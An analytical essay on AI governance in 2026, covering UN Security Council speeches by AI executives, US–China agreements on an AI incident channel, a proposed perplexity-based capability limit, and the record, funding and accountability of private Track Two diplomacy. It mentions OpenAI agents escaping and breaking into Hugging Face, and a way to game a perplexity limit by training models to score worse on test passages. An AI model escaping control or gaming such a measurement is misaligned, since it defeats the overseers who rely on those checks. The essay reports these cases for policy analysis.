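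Agreeing to the ban would be much easier than verifying it. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons under the 1972 convention, which lacked a system for verification. To verify the ban, foreign testers would have to test a country's best models with questions about dangerous biology, or at least about harmless substitutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had refused to give even the friendly British government their models' weights. The Chinese and American governments seem unlikely to offer each other more access than that.

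The two Americans were also asking the Council for something their president had ruled out. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Because the United States has a veto in the Security Council, no binding resolution could pass without his agreement. The speeches could succeed only by changing minds in Washington or by making it more awkward for Trump to refuse.

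### How governments answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that each government should build its own expertise and that international cooperation should focus on sharing good practice. The next morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

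China took a somewhat different position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg observes that Xi's words closely matched what speakers had told the Council. But Xi may not have taken them from the speakers, since he and Biden had already promised in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

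Fu and Amodei both asked for stronger rules but may have wanted different ones. Xi's main requests in Washington included looser American controls on advanced chips, while Anthropic supports the controls. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Amodei was a poor messenger to Beijing because Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American who wanted to limit their chips also wanted to slow down their AI research.

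Britain was more receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not rely on technology companies to protect the public, and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Bengio on the race, and Delangue on open models

Bengio supported international rules but rejected the companies' account of why they were needed. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices". He said the companies had made those choices themselves.

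Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race, had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the risks were bigger than any one company.

Bengio and Amodei can both be right, because a company needs a government or an agreement to slow down its rivals, but not to delay its own next model. Bengio was right to press that point. Altman's claim that OpenAI can slow down alone also makes it harder for the company to blame competition if it later releases something dangerous.

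Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. His staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, which customers can use only through the companies that own them, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then turned to a Chinese open model, which anybody can download and run. "The world needs open-source AI more than ever to defend itself," he said, as reported in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

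The example is a good one, because a defender studying an attack has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and a safeguard that cannot tell them apart will stop both. But the Chinese model would have helped the attackers just as readily, and no developer can withdraw an open model after criminals have copied it. One successful defence does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Companies could also solve part of Delangue's problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions of closed models. Delangue had a commercial interest in the issue, since Hugging Face depends on open models.

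Roytburg made the familiar criticism that extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace are easiest for a few rich companies to afford, and that Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell closed models. The two men told the Council they wanted elected governments, not laboratories, to make the most important decisions. This answers the complaint that they want to govern AI themselves, but not the complaint about cost. How serious the cost problem is depends on whether the rules cover only frontier models.

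Roytburg also cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to show that American technology companies were not united behind the two men. Meta can afford safety tests as easily as OpenAI or Anthropic can, so Zuckerberg ought to have welcomed strict rules if they only helped rich companies.

### The agreement of 24 September

The US and Chinese governments had started talks on AI before the speeches. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York earlier that week for regular trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that these talks included the two countries' first AI dialogue. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

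Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and approved both the dialogue and the channel. That evening they dined with Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman, who had addressed the Security Council the day before.

According to a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The dialogue and the channel together are the seventh item on that list.

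Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, but neither defined what would count as an incident. Kratsios wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That description is fair, because the leaders agreed to talk and to set up a means of doing so, but did not limit what either country could build.

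### What an incident channel would need

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to alert another to a serious AI event. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

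Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer has not reported the escape. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it, and hire technical staff to handle the reports.

The government that receives an alert also has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a hospital network fails, and officials think there is a 70% chance that a foreign AI agent caused the failure by accident and a 30% chance that someone ordered the attack. The foreign government calls to say it was an accident. If it would make that call after 90% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks, the officials should raise the probability of an accident only from 70% to about 78%.

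Suppose the foreign government also provides technical records when it calls. It would hand over genuine records after 80% of accidents, and could forge convincing ones after only 10% of attacks. The estimated chance that the incident was an accident then rises to about 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why a telephone line alone would do little to calm a government that suspected an attack. The retired officers and Chinese experts who met in Thailand in 2024 had reached the same conclusion about AI weapons. A warning before the victim notices anything is also persuasive, because an attacker would seldom give one.

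Good records may reveal how a company's model works or where a country's defences are weak. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two governments protected such information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the September agreement. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither government wants to give much away.

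### Shenzhen and the November exchange

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

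Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that the technology must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Trump said that both leaders wanted AI regulations.

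The next day Bessent announced a larger result on television. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

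VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the meeting, so it is hard to know which rule the two leaders agreed on. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, about nuclear weapons only, but the White House published it. One side described the newer agreement on television, but without a written text it is easy to disown. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people.

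Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Chinese officials objected, but Xi still met Trump. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new limits, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington would test the improvement in relations.

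The leaders' meeting did not include the AI exchange promised in September. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the exchange for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks, with He's and Bessent's teams settling the agenda in person and online. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested on the Chinese news site Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the exchange took place on the 27th, and no result is known. The dialogue had so far led to a plan for a channel, but there was no public sign that the channel was working.

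### Speeches, Mythos or state interest

The speeches of 23 September are the least likely cause of this opening, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue four months earlier and Bessent had proposed the incident channel before Amodei asked the Security Council for something similar. Altman and Amodei could have used their access to make the same suggestions privately during the summer. But Track Two participants had been discussing AI accidents since 2019, so Bessent had many other possible sources for the idea.

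Mythos is more likely to have influenced the talks. Officials credited alarm over the model with renewing interest in them, and the dates fit. Governments plan state visits well ahead, so Mythos was not the reason for the summit itself, but it probably helped put AI on the agenda. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents may explain why a general dialogue on AI in May had by September become a specific plan for reporting incidents. If so, the attack contributed more to the incident channel than the speech by OpenAI's chief executive did.

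Neither event explains why the two leaders were willing to make agreements at all. They wanted to preserve a trade truce and needed results to announce at three meetings in one year. An AI dialogue was easy to deliver, and they placed it in the trade talks under the officials already managing the truce. State interest also limited what they agreed to. The United States kept its chip controls, China kept trying to catch up, and neither government accepted any restriction on its own developers.

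Most plausibly, the truce made an agreement possible and Mythos made AI an urgent subject for it. Anthropic influenced the talks mainly through what it had built, and no founder had to persuade anyone in Beijing. Norman Cousins's visits, by contrast, mattered because of what he told Khrushchev and Kennedy.

### A proposed limit on capability

Warnings from inside the industry continued after Shenzhen. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

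On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Brockman had spent heavily that year to elect opponents of strict AI regulation. That is compatible with supporting an agreement among developers, which would let the companies set the limits rather than legislators. Any such agreement would still need a way to deal with a company that refused to join.

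On 30 November, Amodei also published an essay urging caution. Chinese experts soon rejected both appeals at a forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

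The Chinese experts did not dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua said AI had already begun to help improve itself. Gong wanted AI to have safety standards and mandatory incident reporting, as civil aviation does. Triolo said an incident channel would need something similar, so the channel is more likely to win Chinese support than a slowdown is. The experts were presumably resisting pressure on China to slow down too, since a slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up.

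A limit is useful only if developers can measure when they have reached it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. For a passage of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gave the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product would be 1/256 and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

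The measure is attractive for an agreement between rivals because a computer can calculate it from any text, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. Arms control has often depended on finding such a number, though even the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests led to long arguments over measurement.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a company could train a model to predict the test passages slightly worse without making it less able to write software or break into a network.

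Kaplan also objected that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more powerful, and perhaps more dangerous, while their official scores stayed the same.

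## How often private diplomacy works, and who answers for it

Nobody knows how often private diplomacy works, because nobody has a list of everyone who has tried it. Researchers can compare only the attempts that left a record.

The political scientist Lior Lehrs has compared individual envoys rather than conferences. His article *Private Peace Entrepreneurs in Conflict Resolution Processes* (2016) covers private citizens without official authority who start corresponding with officials on the other side of a conflict, hoping to help end it. Lehrs drew on a wide range of cases and looked for what helped these people influence the official process. Influence is a modest test of success, since an envoy can influence negotiations that still fail. The article's narrow scope would exclude Leo Szilard's warning to Roosevelt, because Szilard was writing to the president of the country where he lived.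 It would also exclude conferences where scientists met only other scientists.

Lehrs found that unofficial resources partly make up for envoys' lack of authority. Envoys can work through decision-makers, public opinion, the rival side or a third party. Norman Cousins used all four, if the Vatican counts as the third party.

Lehrs later wrote a book about four envoys: Cousins; Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture who met President Reagan about twenty times; Brendan Duddy, a businessman in Northern Ireland; and Uri Avnery, an Israeli journalist. *Unofficial peace diplomacy* (Bramsen, 2023), a review of the book, emphasises personal relationships, trust and networks.

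Duddy and Avnery had each won the trust of an armed movement. Duddy secretly linked the Irish Republican Army (IRA) with the British government, which used the channel on and off for about twenty years. Avnery met the PLO leader Yasser Arafat in Beirut in 1982, while the Israeli army was besieging the city, but his access was of little use because no Israeli government would negotiate with the PLO until 1993. Four cases can show how an envoy gains influence, but they can't show how often this happens.

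### What survives the trip home

Studies of Track Two talks mainly examine transfer, the spread of ideas from the talks to people outside them. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye compared regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. She examined whether participants came to think about security more cooperatively, and whether their ideas then reached the public or influenced governments. Kaye calls the step in between filtering, in which participants adopt ideas from the talks as their own. For example, officials in Delhi will probably be more receptive to an idea that an Indian general presents as his own than to one he says he heard from a Pakistani.

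Ideas can get lost at any of these steps. Kaye groups the limits on such talks under elites, domestic constraints and the regional environment. Her remedies include inviting a wider range of people and finding institutions or mentors to support the talks.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman listed three ways Track Two talks can influence official negotiations. They can train people who later become negotiators, supply specific ideas, or create a political climate in which negotiation is possible. Researchers can trace negotiators through their careers and sometimes ideas through documents, but a change in climate leaves almost no evidence. Peter Jones, who has both run and studied Track Two talks, uses Kelman's list. Christian Ruhl sets it out in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving away their money.

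According to Ruhl, Kaye thought the main effect of the Middle Eastern talks was to create "a vast network of influential policy elites" who were more open to cooperation. If so, researchers who count treaties will miss most of what the talks did. They could measure the size of the network instead, but then they could judge the talks a success even if no government ever changed a policy.

### Why the success rate looks too high

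People remember successes more than failures. Suppose that ten of 100 private missions succeed. If eight of the ten successes lead to a memoir or a history, but only nine of the 90 failures do, a reader will find 17 accounts, eight of them about successes, and conclude that nearly half of private missions work.

Participants also write many of the accounts. Middle East Quarterly's *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004) reviews a book on Israeli–Palestinian talks by two Israelis and two Palestinians who had long taken part in them. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), written for the think tank Pacific Forum, assesses a series of US–China talks. A Pentagon agency sponsored the research. According to CGSR, a research centre that has also held such talks, the same agency had enlisted Pacific Forum and others to convene them. Insiders know things that outsiders can't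 find out, but few of them want to conclude that twenty years of their own work achieved nothing.

Claims of success also tend to be stronger in material written for donors. In the research guide, Ruhl writes that people credit the Pugwash conferences with several treaties, but warns that self-promotion makes some such claims hard to evaluate. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, which ends by inviting donations, states without caveat that the conferences led to that treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

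Secrecy hides failures, and it can leave doubt about who sent even a famous message. In 1993 the British government published a message that it said the republican leader Martin McGuinness had sent through its secret channel with the IRA. The message said that the conflict was over and asked for advice on ending it. McGuinness denied sending it.

The hardest problem in judging the effect of private diplomacy is that envoys often arrive when leaders already want an agreement. In one of the few attempts to measure the effect, Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts supported it. Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence, and a simple example shows why. Suppose official talks succeed 60% of the time when leaders are willing and 20% when they are not. If half of the conflicts with only official talks have willing leaders, 40% of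 those talks will succeed. If private envoys prefer promising conflicts, and 70% of the ones they join have willing leaders, 48% of those talks will succeed. That success rate is 1.2 times as high, even though the envoys in this example have no effect.

### What would show that an envoy mattered

The best evidence that a private envoy influenced a leader would be a dated document from the leader's own files in which the leader changes position and cites the envoy's message as the reason. A letter of thanks to the envoy is weaker evidence because it may just be polite. It would also be good evidence if a distinctive phrase or mistake from the envoy's paper turned up in an official memo, or if the leader had recently rejected the same proposal from a diplomat.

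Meetings cancelled for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a volcanic eruption or a participant's illness, could also help. If governments behave the same way after cancelled meetings as after meetings that went ahead, the meetings probably matter less than their organisers think. Researchers would need many cancellations to learn much from this.

An episode from 2020 comes closer than most to meeting these standards. A former Pentagon official told Ruhl that Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea that autumn and raised the alarm through Track Two and Track 1.5 talks. In this account, the warning was passed up through the Pentagon, and American leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, did make such a call, but he told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence reports had prompted it. Both accounts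 could be true, since intelligence agencies read reports of such talks. A historian would need to know which report reached Milley first to settle the matter.

Ruhl is more sceptical that a trip to Prague gave Henry Kissinger the idea of a deal between the United States and China. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, went there in 1967 through his Pugwash contacts and heard from a Czech with intelligence connections that Moscow feared such a deal. He helped arrange one a few years later, but Ruhl thinks he might easily have had the idea anyway from his study of European history.

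To produce better evidence, organisers could record before a meeting which government they hope to influence, on what question and by when, and deposit that record in a university library. Ten years later, anyone could count the successes and failures, including the failures that nobody would otherwise have written about.

### What $200,000 buys

In Founders Pledge's experience, a session of unofficial talks usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. The charity gave $100,000 to the Brookings talks with China on military AI and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological weapons. It recommends good hotels, business-class flights and, where culturally appropriate, subsidised alcohol, because organisers told Ruhl that the real progress happens at the bar. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States,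 and calls them one of the most underfunded ways to reduce catastrophic risks. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is one of the largest funders of these talks and raises money for more.

To decide whether the talks are good value, a donor needs to know how likely a war is, how bad it would be and how much one meeting changes the odds. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* combines three models to put the chance of a major war in the next century at about one in three. One model assumes that the past rate of about two major wars a century will continue, another draws the size of each war from a distribution in which a few are enormous, and the third assumes that the world has been safer since 1945. The report weights the models by a subjective judgment of how convincing each one is, so a reader who trusts the third model more will get a lower number.

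Guesses about the worst outcomes are even less certain. *Great power conflict*, an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of this range is 40 times the bottom, so any estimate of value that uses it will be at least as uncertain.

The effect of a single meeting is the hardest part to guess. Suppose a meeting costs $200,000, the chance of a major war is one in three, and the war would kill 60 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War. The expected number of deaths is then 20 million, and the value of the meeting depends on what fraction of the risk it removes.

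| Share of the risk that one session removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | $100,000 |

Malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the talks are an excellent use of money if the first line is right and a poor one if the third is. A donor could not determine which line is right using evidence from any dialogue.

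The talks could also do harm, for example by spreading exaggerated claims about a rival's weapons. If a session has a 60% chance of removing one-millionth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, the cost per life rises from $10,000 to $50,000. At even odds, the session achieves nothing on average. The summary of the conflict report warns that work in this field often carries large downside risks. Yet Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, which recommends an organisation that hosts such talks to donors, describes programmes of this kind as having "high upside, minimal downside". Careful organisers can reduce the risks, but if a donor assumes almost no downside, that assumption largely determines the estimated cost per life.

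A funder might reply that one great success would justify many failures. This may be true, but it makes the programme almost impossible to evaluate. If one session in 50 has a large effect, a funder who pays for 20 has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no large effect, which is the same result that useless sessions would produce.

### Dr Logan goes to Paris

In June 1798 George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, sailed for Europe at his own expense to prevent a war with France. French ships were seizing American merchant vessels, and the two countries had begun to fight at sea. Logan carried a letter of introduction from the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, but no mandate. In Paris he met the foreign minister, Talleyrand, and France soon lifted an embargo on American ships and released captured sailors. But Talleyrand was already sending friendly signals through an American diplomat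 in The Hague, so it is hard to say what Logan achieved, as it is with most later envoys.

The Federalists, who controlled Congress, were furious that a supporter of Jefferson had conducted his own foreign policy. They passed the Logan Act, which President John Adams signed in January 1799. It makes it a crime for a citizen, "without authority of the United States", to correspond with a foreign government "with intent to influence the measures or conduct of any foreign government" in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. The maximum penalty is now three years in prison. Citizens may still seek redress from a foreign government for an injury it has done them.

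Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer who had argued in a newspaper for a separate western country allied with France. The United States bought Louisiana from France that year, and prosecutors dropped the case. In 1852 they charged Jonas Levy, a merchant who had written to the president of Mexico about a proposed railway, but they could not obtain the original letter. A federal judge said in 1964 that the Act's wording might be too vague to be constitutional, though he did not have to decide the question. Logan himself became a senator, and nobody prosecuted him when he made another private peace trip, to London, in 1810.

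The Act has therefore worked mainly as a threat. It stopped Szilard from sending his letter to Stalin but not Cyrus Eaton from visiting Khrushchev. President Trump said in 2019 that the former secretary of state John Kerry should be prosecuted for talking to Iran's foreign minister, but Kerry was not charged. A law like this restrains cautious people more than reckless ones, when it should probably do the opposite. Founders Pledge advises organisers to make clear that they are unofficial and to keep their own government informed. This is sensible, but the Act does not define "authority", so nobody can be sure how much official approval is enough.

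Israel banned meetings with PLO officials in 1986 and enforced the law. It later jailed Abie Nathan, a former air force pilot who ran a pirate radio station for peace, twice for meeting Arafat. Parliament repealed the ban in January 1993, the same month the Oslo talks began.

Americans sometimes confuse the Logan Act, which concerns what they say to foreign governments, with the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which mostly concerns what people say to Americans on a foreign government's behalf. Congress passed the 1938 law to expose Nazi propaganda. It allows people to do political work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign government, or under its control, but requires them to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contacts and payments.

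An executive who returns from Beijing and says that China wants to cooperate on AI does not have to register as a foreign agent just for holding that opinion. The law might apply if Chinese officials asked the executive to take that message to Congress, but much depends on what counts as a request. A federal appeals court said in 1982 that a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. The law exempts genuine academic and scientific work but not political activity, and Track Two participants often do both. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison, though in 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

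### Power without an election

Neither law has much bearing on a donor who pays for a conference or a founder who warns a president. Americans have a constitutional right to petition their own government, but some can do it in private meetings with its leaders.

The Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and that citizens should scrutinize it like any other. Voters can remove a minister and customers can leave a company, but a foundation answers to neither voters nor customers. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. If a donor's tax deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 grant for unofficial talks costs the public $35,000 in lost revenue, yet the public has no say in who attends or what they discuss.

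Reich thinks foundations can serve a democracy by funding slow, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid, as long as the public can later decide whether to adopt the results. The Harvard study of Soviet nuclear weapons that Carnegie supported meets this condition, because Congress debated the resulting programme and voted for it. A private back channel does not meet it as easily, since voters may never learn that it existed.

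*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a harsher argument about AI, accusing industry laboratories and AI safety organisations of subverting democratic processes by taking over decisions about how much risk to human life is acceptable. It argues that they justify the risks they accept by citing a supposed arms race and speculative existential dangers, and that this speeds up military use of AI and weakens safety standards. Many donors in this field want the opposite result, but the objection still applies to them because it also concerns who decides.

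Defenders of private envoys usually argue that the envoys decide nothing, since a government can ignore them, disown them or refuse to see them, and elected leaders still have to approve any agreement. This is a good argument when the government has its own experts and several sources of advice. It is weaker when officials depend on the envoys to explain the subject. Ruhl describes unofficial talks as a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do work that governments lack the time or knowledge to do. The more a government needs this help, the harder it will be for it to reject the advice that comes with it.

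Reich's objection also applies to Ruhl's own case for the talks. Ruhl thinks their greatest strength is that they can raise a danger with several governments at once through eminent scientists and elder statesmen, which costs less than ordinary campaigning and leaves less room for misunderstanding. An impressive setting and a selective guest list add "an aura of authority and legitimacy". But ordinary campaigning is slow and expensive partly because opponents get to reply, and donors who bypass it don't have to face those replies. Ruhl acknowledges part of this problem, warning that funders could promote one group of experts over the rest and noting that some of the talks lean slightly liberal and need more participants from the right.

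### Disclosure, debriefing and mixed money

Complete openness would ruin most private talks, because participants would give speeches for the record. But organisers could still publish who paid, who attended and which participants work for companies with a stake in the subject, while keeping the conversation confidential for ten or twenty years. Participants in real danger at home would need an exception. Publishing the names would also help officials judge whose interests a proposal from the talks serves.

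Debriefing is meant to protect participants and governments from being misled. After a meeting, organisers can ask participants what they heard, request evidence for surprising claims and compare notes with the organisers of other dialogues. Few organisers did this systematically. Leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several dialogues on the same topics.

Founders Pledge says it helped create a twice-yearly meeting at the US National Academies in Washington with a grant of $429,000. According to its paper *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, the meeting brings together the organisers of talks with China, Russia and India, their main funders, and officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons agency and the National Security Council. Officials can compare what different groups have heard, which makes it harder for a foreign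 government to plant a false story with one of them. But the meeting also gives donors regular access to officials, and it makes envoys answerable only to the executive branch. A confidential report to the relevant committees of Congress would involve elected representatives, including members of the opposition.

Funding from several sources can reduce any one donor's control. *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge had launched a joint fund for nuclear research, with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Founders Pledge argues in its guide that coalitions of funders can also calm fears of undue influence, and that money for unofficial talks should ideally come from neutral countries. A coalition helps less if its members consult the same advisers and worry about the same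 dangers, because they will choose much the same participants as a single donor would and may all lose interest at the same time.

If a government helped fund the talks, legislators could question one of the funders, but a new administration could withdraw the money, as happened to the unofficial nuclear talks with China. Talks with both public and private funders would be more likely to survive the loss of either, though Chinese participants might reasonably wonder which funder had set the agenda.
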